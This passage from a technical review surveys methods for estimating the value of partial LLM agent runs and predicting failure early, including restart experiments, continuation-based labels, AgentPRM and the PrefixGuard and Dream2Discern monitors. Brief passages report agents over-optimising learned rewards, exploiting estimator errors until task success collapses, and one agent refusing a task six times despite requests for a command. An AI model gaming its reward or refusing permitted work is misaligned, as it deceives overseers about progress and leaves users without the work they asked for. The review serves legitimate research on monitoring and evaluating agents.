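The calculation behind these figures assumes that the value-based rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded, but it counts against each judge the successful runs that the judge flagged. On failed runs alone, restarting at the GPT-6 judges' labels gave an expected success rate of 0.32, slightly higher than the 0.29 for the measured restart points. These two judges therefore did worse overall only because they would have interrupted successful runs, and that loss is estimated from ten transcripts. GPT-5.5 and o3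 also did worse on the failed runs, at 0.16 and 0.12, because they tended to mark late steps or none.

The assumption that favours the value-based rule cannot hold for all of its restarts. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. All attempts at a task have the same prefix at step 0, so a rule that depends on the prefix cannot restart only the attempts that will fail. By the paper's figures for individual runs, these 13 runs account for about 0.05 of the 0.13 gain.

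Shen and colleagues also carried out real restarts, with eight new attempts for each of the 30 runs, limited to the steps that would have remained. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded. The original attempts had led them to predict 45%, and the estimated value of continuing was 26%. The result looks different when the runs with a restart point at step 0 are separated from the rest:

| Restart point | Runs | Value of continuing | Predicted success of a restart | Observed success |
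|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Later step | 17 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| All | 30 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

At step 0, restarting and continuing are the same, and the two measured rates agree. The prediction was too high because the rule selects tasks on which the original attempts happened to go well. At the later restart points, a fresh attempt succeeded about twice as often as a continuation. In the scikit-learn run, seven of eight new attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that some runs are worth abandoning early, although the measured advantage is probably somewhat too large. The rule picks the first step whose estimated value is low enough, which favours steps whose estimates were low by chance, and the researchers did not use new samples to remeasure the value of continuing. They also did not try real restarts at the steps the judges labelled. *Monitor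 Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which evaluates restart decisions with the same coding scaffold on SymPy tasks, guards against this kind of selection bias by choosing its cutoffs on some tasks and testing them on others.

Finding a restart point this way takes hundreds of attempts, so it makes no sense to use it to decide whether to make one more. The curves are useful in practice as a reference for testing estimators that need less compute, though each describes only one agent with one budget. Both agents in the study were Qwen models in the same scaffold. Restarting at the measured point raised the weaker agent's expected success by only 0.05, because a fresh attempt by that agent often fails too and rarely succeeds within a few steps.

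### Other ways to intervene in a run

Shen and colleagues changed only the agent's random choices. Other experiments make a specific change at one step and then let the agent continue. This can show what about the step mattered, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes five such interventions. The basic one redraws a single decision from the unchanged policy, but the paper warns that this also redraws every later decision. Suppose a run has a value of 0.6 at the start and fails because of step 30. If we redraw step 1, about 60% of the new runs will succeed, even though step 1 did no harm, because the agent gets another chance at step 30. The paper proposes a rule for finding the point at which a run becomes committed to its outcome. Value curves account for the redrawing of later decisions by comparing continuations from just before a step with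 continuations from just after it. Later decisions are redrawn in both sets, so apart from sampling error, the difference in their success rates is due to the step itself.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also treats redrawing as the main intervention. It rejects deleting a step because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally encounter. It also points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect through the choices that follow. The file search in the Matplotlib run fits this description.

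Search tasks allow a narrower deletion. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents returned by a search, keeps everything before that point identical, and reruns the agent from there. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document. If the agent makes random choices, that conclusion requires several continuations with the document and several without it, because two continuations from the same state will usually differ anyway.

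*DoVer* (2025) goes further and tries to repair failed runs of systems in which several agents cooperate. It forms a hypothesis about where the failure arose, edits the messages at that point, and reruns the system to see whether the edit helps. It rescued 18 to 28% of failed attempts at web research tasks from two benchmarks, AssistantBench and GAIA, and 49% of failures on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. A successful edit gives the developer a repair, which a value curve cannot do. Using that success as evidence about the cause requires a comparison with unedited reruns from the same point, because some of those would have succeeded too. In the scikit-learn run, almost any intervention at step 1 would have appeared to work. The method also requires software that can save and restore the system's state. Part of the paper's analysis relies on a language model to judge whether the agents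 made progress and carried out the intervention.

In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) saves the state of a simulated robot and its control model at regular points in a run, then tries several interventions from each saved state. It repeats each intervention, and every attempt runs until it succeeds or uses up the remaining budget. Because the number of attempts is small, *RESCUE* replaces the raw success rate with a cautious estimate, the 25th percentile of the range of rates consistent with the results. Four successes in eight attempts count as about 0.39 instead of 0.50. With this estimate, a few lucky attempts are less likely to make a failing run look recoverable, but many recoverable runs are underestimated.

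## Estimators trained on the results of repeated continuations

Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations to measure the values along an average run, and each further run would take about as many. Researchers can instead sample continuations for one set of runs, train an estimator on the results, and use it to predict the value of any new prefix without more sampling.

### From success rates to labels

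The label for a prefix is the fraction q of its K continuations that succeed. Training minimizes either the squared error, (g − q)², or the cross-entropy between q and the estimator's prediction g. As with copied labels, the best prediction is the average label of all prefixes with the same input.

Each label has a standard error of

√(V(1 − V) / K).

When the true success rate V is 0.5, a label estimated from K continuations has a standard error of 0.18 for K = 8 and 0.09 for K = 32. At V = 0.1, the corresponding errors are 0.11 and 0.05. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many continuations. The noise also affects testing, because even an estimator that gave every value exactly would have a mean squared error of 0.031 against labels from eight continuations at V = 0.5.

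Labels of this kind take a lot of computation to produce. A corpus of 1,000 runs with ten checkpoints per run needs 80,000 continuations at eight per checkpoint, or 320,000 at 32 per checkpoint. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, an average continuation covers about half a run, so 80,000 continuations amount to about 40,000 full runs. For an agent that takes 61 steps per run, like the one in the Matplotlib example, that is about 2.4 million steps, not counting the work of restoring the environment.

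For the same money, researchers could collect 40,000 new runs and copy each run's outcome to ten of its prefixes, which would give far more independent outcomes. The advantage of continuations is that neighbouring prefixes of one failed run can get different labels, such as 0.28 after step 5 and 0 after step 6 of the Matplotlib run.

### Labelling rules from Math-Shepherd to QLASS

Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled the steps of mathematical solutions by having a model complete each partial solution several times. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule common in this line of work, which labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If each of K independent continuations succeeds with probability V, the expected label is 1 − (1 − V)^K, which is usually much higher than V. The label indicates whether the agent can still succeed, but gives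 little information about how likely success is.

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, applied continuations to agents in a method called IPR. They labelled steps in a simulated web shop (WebShop), a database task and a text game of household chores (ALFWorld). A fixed agent, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, continued five times from each step, and the label was the average final reward. They used the labels mainly to train the agent directly. At each step of a successful GPT-4 run, they compared GPT-4's action with the agent's own and trained the agent to prefer GPT-4's action if its label was higher by a set amount and the agent's attempt ended with a lower reward. The trained agent's average reward over the tasks was 69.4, against 66.4 for the best method that used only final outcomes. The required difference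 in labels was only 0.01 in WebShop, where five continuations probably leave much larger random differences, so some of the preferred actions may have been no better than the rejected ones.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an estimator on values from a search tree. An agent built on Llama-3-8B samples several possible next actions from a prefix, continues from each to the end, and averages the rewards. The search then returns to branches with high rewards or few visits, and passes the new results back up the tree. The researchers fitted the estimator to these averages by squared error, leaving out prefixes with few visits. The averages can differ from the prefix's value under the agent's own choices because the search merges identical actions. If the agent takes an action worth 0.9 four times out of five and one worth 0.1 otherwise, the prefix has a value of 0.74, but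 weighting the two branches equally gives 0.5.

Xia and colleagues used the estimator to pick the best of five attempts at nine kinds of task. The average score rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5. A model trained only on final outcomes reached 54.7, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge reached 52.1. With a fine-tuned agent on ALFWorld, however, the estimator and the outcome-trained model both scored 94.8.

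Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, also built search trees, but labelled each step with the value of the best branch that followed instead of the average, discounted for distance. To save compute, they branched only in about the first three to five steps and stopped expanding branches that ended with no reward. Later steps therefore have only one recorded successor, and their labels are essentially copies of the run's own outcome, discounted.

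The rules label the same prefix very differently. The table shows the expected label under three of them, assuming independent continuations, no discounting and, for the best-branch rule, five branches with one continuation each.

| True value | Average of the continuations | Best of 5 branches | Any success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
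| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A step that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10% lowers the any-success label only from 1.00 to 0.81. Only the average result across continuations measures the full drop in value. An estimator trained on any-success labels might still find a point of no return, but it would miss many decisive steps.

### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Choudhury's method and the later one by Xi and colleagues are both called AgentPRM; the name refers here to the later one. Xi and colleagues argue that an estimator should capture both the chance of eventual success, which they call promise, and the change from one step to the next, which they call progress. If M_t is the estimator's prediction after step t and q_t is the training target, the loss for that step is

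½(M_t − q_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (q_t − q_{t−1})]²,

with β set to 1. The first term is the usual squared error. The second compares the predicted change with the change in the target, which is the quantity that matters for locating a failure. Suppose two neighbouring predictions are each wrong by 0.1. If both are too high, the predicted change is correct and the second term is zero. If one is too high and the other too low, the predicted change is off by 0.2 and the second term adds 0.04.

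Xi and colleagues compute their targets without extra continuations, using a form of temporal-difference learning, Sutton's method of moving each prediction towards the next one. In its simplest version, only the last step uses the actual outcome, and information about outcomes spreads back to earlier steps over many rounds of training. The method works because the expected change in value from one step to the next is zero, so a correct prediction at the next step equals, on average, the correct value at the current step.

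AgentPRM blends predictions from several later steps with the outcome. Without discounting, and with T as the last step, the published formulas reduce to

q_t = (1 − λ)[M_t + λM_{t+1} + … + λ^(T−t−1) M_{T−1}] + λ^(T−t) Y.

λ controls how much the target q_t depends on the outcome. At λ = 1, q_t is a copied label. Xi and colleagues used λ = 0.95. They limited WebShop runs to six rounds, so the outcome makes up at least 77% of every target there. With the same λ, the outcome would make up 7% of the target after step 6 of the 57-step Matplotlib run, and the rest would come from the estimator's own predictions.

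Those predictions may be wrong. Suppose an agent often writes a plausible patch that has only a 20% chance of passing, and the estimator gives it 70%. Training on that prediction teaches the estimator to overvalue the earlier steps too, whereas fresh continuations would correct the error. Errors of 0.01 per step could add up to 0.6 over 60 steps if they all had the same sign. In controlled experiments on reinforcement learning from recorded data, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that such errors accumulate with task length and are associated with poor performance. Larger models did not fix the problem. Xi and colleagues did not measure this bias in their main experiments, and their agent tasks lasted at most 20 rounds.

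The choice of λ also affects the progress term. Targets at neighbouring steps share most of their content, so the change in the target is small even when the value falls sharply. From the formula above,

q_t − q_{t−1} = (1 − λ)(q_t − M_{t−1}).

Suppose the prediction before a step is 0.60 and the target after it averages 0.10. With λ = 0.95, the progress term trains the estimator towards a fall of 0.025 instead of 0.50. The first term counteracts this, but the combined loss, as published, would still tend to shrink large drops. Steadier predictions may help to choose between actions, but they could make a decisive step harder to find. Targets from separate sets of continuations before and after the step would not have this problem.

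### How AgentPRM performed

Xi and colleagues tested the estimator by letting it guide a search. At every step, the search keeps the eight partial runs with the highest predictions and samples eight next actions for each. The tasks were WebShop, BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) and TextCraft (crafting items by recipe), with 90 to 100 test cases each. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the scores were:

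| Estimator | Training label | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Verdict on the finished run | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Earlier process model | Outcome copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | Blended targets, with progress term | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large, though the TextCraft gain is uncertain because it is based on only about 100 cases. On BabyAI, the earlier process model did almost as well. Performance fell when Xi and colleagues removed the progress term, so the term helps with choosing actions, whether or not it affects the size of the drops.

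Continuation labels used 1.9 times as many tokens as the temporal-difference targets on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave lower scores in the same search, at 70.5 and 88.3. However, for each task, the continuation method labelled the steps of a single run, with 16 continuations per step and the any-success rule, while the temporal-difference method used 16 separate full runs. The continuation method's lower scores may therefore be due to its less varied runs or its crude labels, and the experiment does not show how averaged continuation labels would have done.

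### Labelling cost and cheaper signals

The computation required for continuations matters even more when an agent's training needs new labels at every update. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it for small models solving mathematics problems in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and gives every word in a solution the same credit, based on the final answer. The researchers added credit for individual segments by cutting each solution at five points, sampling four continuations from each cut, and crediting each segment with the change in the success rate.

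Continuations made up 91% of all generated text, because each original solution had 20 continuations of about half a solution each. After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with segment credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on outcomes alone. With equal numbers of generated tokens, it was 14.3 points less accurate, because it had made only 50 updates while the outcome-only model had made 584. Using one continuation per starting point reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points. Continuations take less time to generate than updates take to compute, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at equal training time. None of the four versions of the dense reward they tested this way did better than outcome-only training.

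A trained estimator avoids most of the tokens that repeated continuations require. Singh and colleagues trained a linear model on earlier solutions to predict value from the policy's internal activations. When they used changes in predicted value to assign credit to segments, accuracy was within two points of outcome-only training at equal tokens and 1.2 points lower at equal training time. These results are for short mathematical solutions. Crediting single steps could help more in long agent runs, but continuations also take more compute there.

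*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that dense supervision helps but that annotating each task is too expensive in every agent setting. Several methods try to avoid using continuations. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare possible tool calls before the agent makes one. A log contains only the call the agent made, so they added comparisons from a tool-use simulator and a language model. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent cite critical turns when it summarises its history, then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the labels depend partly on the agent's judgement.

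Researchers usually judge such signals by training an agent with them, which is expensive and makes it hard to separate the quality of the signal from that of the training setup. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 methods without training an agent, by checking whether each method ranks actions in the same order as the action values of a strong reference agent. Across four environments and six open-weight models, simple prompting consistently beat recently published methods. Any trained estimator should therefore have to beat a prompted model. But a method can rank actions correctly and still misjudge the size of a value drop, and the reference agent's values may differ from those of the agent under study.

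For web agents, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared three progress scores with final success. A score computed from conditions that a program checks in the website's backend matched final success much better than a score for visible changes on the page or a language model's rating of partial completion. The comparison used scores from the end of each run, so it doesn't show how well a score computed early in a run predicts success.

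### When the agent changes

Because prefix values depend on the agent, continuation labels go out of date when developers improve it. In Choudhury's text-game experiments, the first agent succeeded in 64.9% of unseen games, and after three rounds of training the agent succeeded in 88.1%. An estimator calibrated for the first agent would underestimate the later agent's chance of success at the start of a run by about 23 percentage points on average. Choudhury therefore collected 10,000 new runs and trained a new estimator in each round, and penalised the agent for moving too far from the previous round's policy.

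An outdated estimator can still be useful for ranking attempts. Xia and colleagues' estimator, trained on runs by the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent, raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter agent by 12.6 points, more than the 8.8 points it added for the smaller one. Choosing the best of several attempts depends only on how the estimator ranks them, so undervaluing all of the larger agent's attempts by the same amount would not change the choice. It would, however, make a fixed threshold for stopping a run wrong.

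An agent trained to raise the estimator's score may learn to exploit the estimator's errors. Suppose 16 actions have the same true value and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The action with the highest score will be overvalued by about 0.18 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring action can still help if the actions differ in true value. When the first retrained agent used Choudhury's estimator to choose among 16 candidates at every turn, its success rate rose from 73.9% to 84.3%. But repeated training makes overvalued actions more common, including actions unlike any in the estimator's training data.

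Choudhury observed this with an estimator trained on 10,000 runs. The agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the estimator's score on validation data kept rising. Several estimators trained on different parts of the data gave no better warning, because their scores all rose too.

Fresh labels do not fully remove the risk. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues computed segment credit from new continuations throughout training. The credit made little difference at a low weight, but at a high weight accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. This happened even though the training signal still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. The researchers think the model over-optimised the reward, which would fit how sharply it moved away from its starting behaviour. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*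 (2026) reports a more extreme collapse with a different dense reward, in which ALFWorld agents trained to predict the next observation came to do so almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

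## Prediction studies that copy the final outcome to earlier steps

Copied labels need neither continuations nor annotators, so anyone with a store of finished, graded runs can train an estimator, as Liang and colleagues did for StopLoss. Most work with such estimators has focused on predicting how a run will end, early enough to act on the prediction.

### The recipe on one recorded run

τ²-Bench is a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. In one of them, a customer's phone cannot send picture messages. One recorded attempt lasted 20 steps and ended with the agent handing the customer over, the problem unsolved. The recipe cuts this run after every step and attaches the label 0 to all 20 prefixes. A successful attempt at the same task supplies prefixes with the label 1. A classifier trained on thousands of such runs can then score a new run after each step.

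The two attempts begin with the same diagnosis and the same top-up of mobile data, so nearly identical prefixes get opposite labels. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, object that the early steps of a failed run may be sound. Their own labels change to "failing" only at the first critical error that the agent never corrects. But an estimator trained on both of the opposite labels can learn that the shared opening has an intermediate value. The objection is stronger when there are few attempts per task, because a sound opening may then appear only in a failed run. A copied label also differs in meaning, since it marks whether the run will fail, while the label used by Pan and colleagues marks whether the agent has already made the error that a judge blames for the failure.

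### How PrefixGuard turns a log into a risk

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 62,227 recorded runs by 39 language models. The figures here come from the September revision, which replaced the results in the original May 2026 paper.

Agent logs differ from one benchmark to the next, so PrefixGuard first converts each step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposed the conversion rules for each benchmark from twelve sample steps, and the researchers fixed them before training. Scoring a new step therefore requires no call to a language model. PrefixGuard then converts the record into a list of 4,096 numbers, each the weight of a word or word pair. The weight is high when the word or pair is frequent in this step and rare in others.

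A small network assigns each step a probability for each of 16 event categories (32 for the longest runs). It learns these categories from the same loss that trains the risk predictor, so it tends to group steps that are similarly predictive of failure. The predictor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the events so far and updates it after each step. Its risk estimate for the same event can therefore differ depending on what came before. The loss averages over the steps of each run before averaging over runs, so that long runs don't count more than short ones.

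Huang and colleagues also changed the label. They chose a warning horizon H and trained the predictor to say whether the run would end in failure within H further steps. If T is the length of the run, the target after step t is

p_t = 1 if Y = 0 and T − t ≤ H, and p_t = 0 otherwise.

With H = 3, only the last four prefixes of the failed 20-step run have a target of 1. With H = ∞, all 20 prefixes do, and the target is the same as the copied label except that 1 means failure instead of success.

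A finite horizon makes the score depend on how close the end is. In the 57-step Matplotlib run, which was practically lost after step 6, H = 3 would give the prefixes after steps 6 to 53 a target of 0, the same as in a successful run. An estimator that fitted these targets perfectly would raise no alarm until after step 54, so it would show that the failing run was about to end but not that it went wrong at step 6. Only the version with H = ∞ estimates the risk as defined earlier.

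### Ranking, recall and lead time

The runs came from WebArena (tasks in a web browser), τ²-Bench, SkillsBench (varied tasks that test packaged agent skills) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). Each benchmark had four to seven horizons, for a total of 24 settings, and Huang and colleagues trained three predictors for each setting. Their average area under the precision-recall curve was higher than any baseline's in all 24. The strongest baseline was a recurrent network that reads only each step's tool name and status. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard's lead over it ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena.

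The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs held out of training. They recorded the highest risk each run reached at any step and chose a threshold that at most 10% of these maxima exceed. They used the maximum because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If future successful runs resemble these, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 10%, though the rate on a particular set of test runs can be higher. On τ²-Bench it was 11 to 13%.

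At this threshold, recall averaged over the horizons ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The next table compares the shortest horizon with the unlimited one. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Mean steps per run | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, H = ∞ | Lead, H = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
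| WebArena | 9.3 | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

Longer horizons gave earlier alarms on all four benchmarks but missed more failures on three of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the misses to noisier targets, since a long horizon marks many prefixes as risky when the failure is still far off. A developer who wants to save computation would accept the lower recall, because stopping a run just before it ends saves almost nothing. One baseline, which flags unusual patterns of tool use, caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but too late to save much, with only 4 to 8% of the run left on average.

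PrefixGuard's area under the curve on WebArena with H = ∞ was 0.95, but 80% of the test prefixes came from failed runs, so random scores would have reached about 0.80. On τ²-Bench with H = 3, its area was 0.70, compared with a random level of 0.09. The areas also include the last prefix of every run, when a warning is useless and the outcome may already be visible. In one τ²-Bench analysis, the researchers left out the final input, which they describe as "outcome-bearing". They report the area without final prefixes only for the simpler finite-state model discussed below. On τ²-Bench, that model's area was 0.46 without final prefixes and about 0.64 with them. The difference is partly because fewer of the remaining prefixes are positive. Final prefixes don't inflate recall and lead, which ignore alarms on the last step.

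A low area may also mean that the evidence has not appeared yet. Huang and colleagues derive the resulting upper limit on the area on the project page for the first version. Suppose that half of the positive prefixes contain visible signs of failure and the other half look exactly like negative ones. The best possible estimator ranks the first half at the top and can only guess at the order of the remaining prefixes. If 8.7% of all prefixes are positive, as on τ²-Bench with H = 3, its area cannot exceed 0.59, whatever the model or the amount of training data.

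Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, to estimate the probability of failure within three steps. Its areas ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, far below PrefixGuard's. The size of this gap overstates the strength of the evidence, because the comparison used only 200 prefixes per benchmark, and on three of the four benchmarks fewer than 20 of them would typically be positive. The model also had no training data showing when runs on a benchmark usually end, and with H = 3 much of the task is guessing when a run will end.

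### Recognising the task or following the run

Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also occurs in its training data. TerminalBench has about 270 training runs for each of its 89 tasks, enough to learn which tasks agents rarely solve. The step records contain file names, error messages and other words that identify the task, whereas the strongest baseline receives little more than a sequence of tool names. Some of PrefixGuard's lead may therefore come from recognising the task. A baseline that predicts only from each task's past success rate would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one. Huang and colleagues state that performance on unseen tasks and agents "remains unmeasured".

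One of the PrefixGuard control experiments fits this suspicion. With H = ∞, a model that averaged the word weights of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did about as well as PrefixGuard on all four benchmarks. Its areas were 0.951, 0.856, 0.972 and 0.963, compared with 0.953, 0.855, 0.967 and 0.963 for PrefixGuard. The average vocabulary of a run is a better indicator of the task and the agent than of when something went wrong. But it also reflects error messages as they accumulate, so the result doesn't prove that the models only recognised tasks. Order did matter for predicting imminent failure. With H = 3, it added about six points on WebArena and SkillsBench.

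The early alarms are ambiguous in the same way. On SkillsBench with H = ∞, the recall and lead in the table imply that PrefixGuard raised its first alarm after about 20% of the steps, on average, in the failed runs it caught. The agent may have made a serious mistake by then, or the task may have looked like one that agents usually fail. In one 96-step run on translating Python code into Scala, a predictor with H = 32 raised an alarm at step 3. The correct target at that point was 0, because the end was 93 steps away. Such an alarm still counts as an early success in recall and lead whenever the run fails.

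To remove differences between tasks, researchers can compare attempts at the same task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, collected 50 attempts per task from each of three models and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. Their model, Precog-RM, converts each action and observation into a vector that represents its meaning, then combines these into one vector for the run. For a new task, it averages the vectors of some labelled successes and of some labelled failures. If d₁ and d₀ are the distances from a new run to these two averages, the predicted chance of success is

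e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀)).

On tasks that Precog-RM had not seen in training, its AUROC among attempts at the same task ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, with about 33 labelled attempts per task. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain these scores, so the runs themselves contain information about the outcome. But that information may come late, because the scores are for finished runs, whose last steps can make a failure obvious. In *Continue or Restart?*, the early prefixes of coding runs were not enough to rank attempts at the same task. Gill and colleagues also trained a variant of Precog-RM for unfinished runs, which abstains when it is unsure.

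Precog-RM carried over to new agents reasonably well. On attempts by a model missing from the training data, Precog-RM's average AUROC was 0.795 after training on runs by one other model and 0.835 after training on runs by two. This suggests that different agents share some signs of failure, although the method still needs a few labelled attempts by the new agent at each task.

### Inspecting a risky path

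An engineer can't tell from a risk of 0.9 where to look. PrefixGuard therefore also builds a deterministic finite automaton from the same event categories. The automaton has numbered states, each with an estimated risk, and each event moves the run from one state to the next. To build it, Huang and colleagues arrange all training runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their events are the same. They then merge nodes whose failure rates are similar and stay similar after each shared next event. The largest difference they allow shrinks as data accumulate, from 27 percentage points for two nodes with 100 prefixes each to 2.7 for two nodes with 10,000 each. The finished automata have between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the setting, and keep about 91% of the GRU's area under the curve.

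In the picture-message task, the two attempts follow the same path at first. The successful agent then checks the phone's settings, switches the network mode from 2G to 4G/5G and restores the service, and its run stays in a low-risk state. The failed agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and repeats repairs that have already failed. Its run enters a state with a risk of 0.97 at step 13 and returns to it at step 19. An engineer who compares the two paths and the recorded actions can see where the attempts diverge and that the failed agent never changed the network mode.

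The alarm at step 13 does not show that step 13 caused the failure. The run seems to have failed because the agent didn't change the network mode, which it could have done at several points before or after the alarm. A high risk at that step means that other runs in a similar state usually failed within three steps. Huang and colleagues did not restart the agent from before and after the step, as Shen and colleagues did for their coding runs, and they call for intervention studies.

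Where an alarm appears can also depend on the random seed used in training. In one TerminalBench run, the agent refused the task six times in a row, although the feedback asked it for a command each time. Two of the three maps trained with different seeds raised an alarm at step 1, and the third raised one only at the very end. For a similar picture-message failure, the alarms came at steps 13, 12 and 13. Each failure was the same for all three maps, so a difference as large as the one in the TerminalBench run can only come from the estimator.

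The map is also coarse. One event category covers both restarting the phone and testing whether it can send messages. On WebArena, the maps could not raise any alarms within the 10% limit because at least 11% of the successful calibration runs passed through each map's riskiest state.

Huang and colleagues added explicit rules to diagnose failures more specifically. In one shopping task, a customer wanted to return some items and exchange a pair of boots, and cared more about the exchange. The failed agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status, and the shop's system then refused the exchange. Another agent made the exchange first and succeeded. A rule about order status identified the blocked exchange, which the risk states alone could not do. Breaking a rule did not always lead to failure. Of 265 successful shopping runs, 21 broke at least one of five such rules, as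 did 19 of 94 failed runs.

### Training on perturbed prefixes

Copying labels takes little work only if the runs already exist. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of a fixed set of runs by making the recorded prefixes harder to classify. Its estimator is a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters that reads the text of a prefix. Training keeps the original weights frozen and adjusts small added matrices, called adapters, and a classifier on top.

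Each round of training starts with 32 prefixes, half from failed runs and half from successful ones. In the "Dream" step, the researchers hold the estimator fixed and compute which small change to its attention weights would raise the loss on these prefixes fastest. They limit the size of the change, and they limit its rank to restrict it to a few directions. If the full change does not raise the loss, they halve it and try again, up to five times. In the "Discern" step, they keep the change in place and train the adapters and the classifier to predict the original outcomes. Then they discard the change and draw new prefixes. The finished estimator runs without any such change.

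For small changes, the loss in the second step is approximately

L + ρg,

where L is the ordinary loss, ρ the size of the change and g the largest increase in loss per unit of change. The method therefore penalises predictions that a slight internal disturbance could overturn. The text of the run never changes, so its label remains correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Discern on AFTraj-2K, a set of runs by cooperating agents, and on StepShield, where a failure is a violation of a safety policy. For failed runs, they trained only on prefixes that end at or after the annotated decisive step. This avoids the problem Pan and colleagues raise, because sound early steps are not labelled as failures. On 332 test runs from AFTraj-2K, the larger version classified 91.5% correctly, compared with 88.8% for the best of the other monitors. On 216 runs from StepShield, the smaller version reached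 90.3%, compared with 79.2% for the best other trained monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only prompted, reached 87.0% on StepShield and had a slightly higher AUROC than either version of Dream2Discern.

The perturbations account for only part of these gains. Without them, the same fine-tuned models classified about 90 to 91% of the AFTraj-2K runs correctly, more than any other monitor. Adding the perturbations raised the larger model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (five runs) and lowered the smaller model's by 0.6 points (two runs). On StepShield, the smaller model classified twelve more runs correctly with the perturbations, and the larger model one more. AUROC rose in all four comparisons, by between 0.003 and 0.031. Each comparison used one training seed, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

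The alarms came much earlier on AFTraj-2K than on StepShield. Zhang and colleagues report a score that combines timeliness with the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Together with the accuracy figures, this score implies that an average of 47 to 64% of the run remained when the larger model raised its first alarm on AFTraj-2K. For the smaller model on StepShield, the range is 15 to 35%. These averages cover all failed runs and count those with no alarm as zero.

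In one AFTraj-2K coding run, Dream2Discern raised its alarm at the annotated error, step 7, where an agent whose job was to test the code replaced a correct median function with one that returned the maximum. The environment reported a failed test two steps later, and the version trained without perturbations reacted only to that report. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate the method. The estimator may have learned to react to steps that annotators would mark rather than to drops in value, because the training prefixes of failed runs all start at an annotated error.

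Before settling on internal perturbations, Zhang and colleagues tried editing the runs. They took 128 mathematics and coding runs and had GPT-5.4-mini replace one action with a plausible alternative, without seeing what came later. The same model then continued the edited runs, producing 326 continuations with verified outcomes. Of those that came from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded, so keeping the original failure label would have mislabeled most of them. Even with the correct new labels, adding the edited runs to the training data made predictions on unseen prefixes worse under the same training budget.

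The 85.7% does not measure how much the edits helped, because there was no comparison with unedited continuations from the same points. GPT-5.4-mini may be a better agent than the one that produced the original run. Some runs in AFTraj-2K also contain deliberately inserted faults, and an agent that resumes before such a fault may never encounter it.

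## Studies in which people or models mark the first mistake

A copied label depends only on how the run ended. Alternatively, a person or model can read the transcript and mark each step as right or wrong, or mark only the first error. A developer can then train an estimator on these marks by labeling every prefix that stops before the first error as sound and every prefix that includes it as failing.

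### The case for reading the transcript

Annotators need only the log of a run, so they can also mark mistakes in runs on live websites or company systems, which nobody can restore to an earlier state for a rerun.

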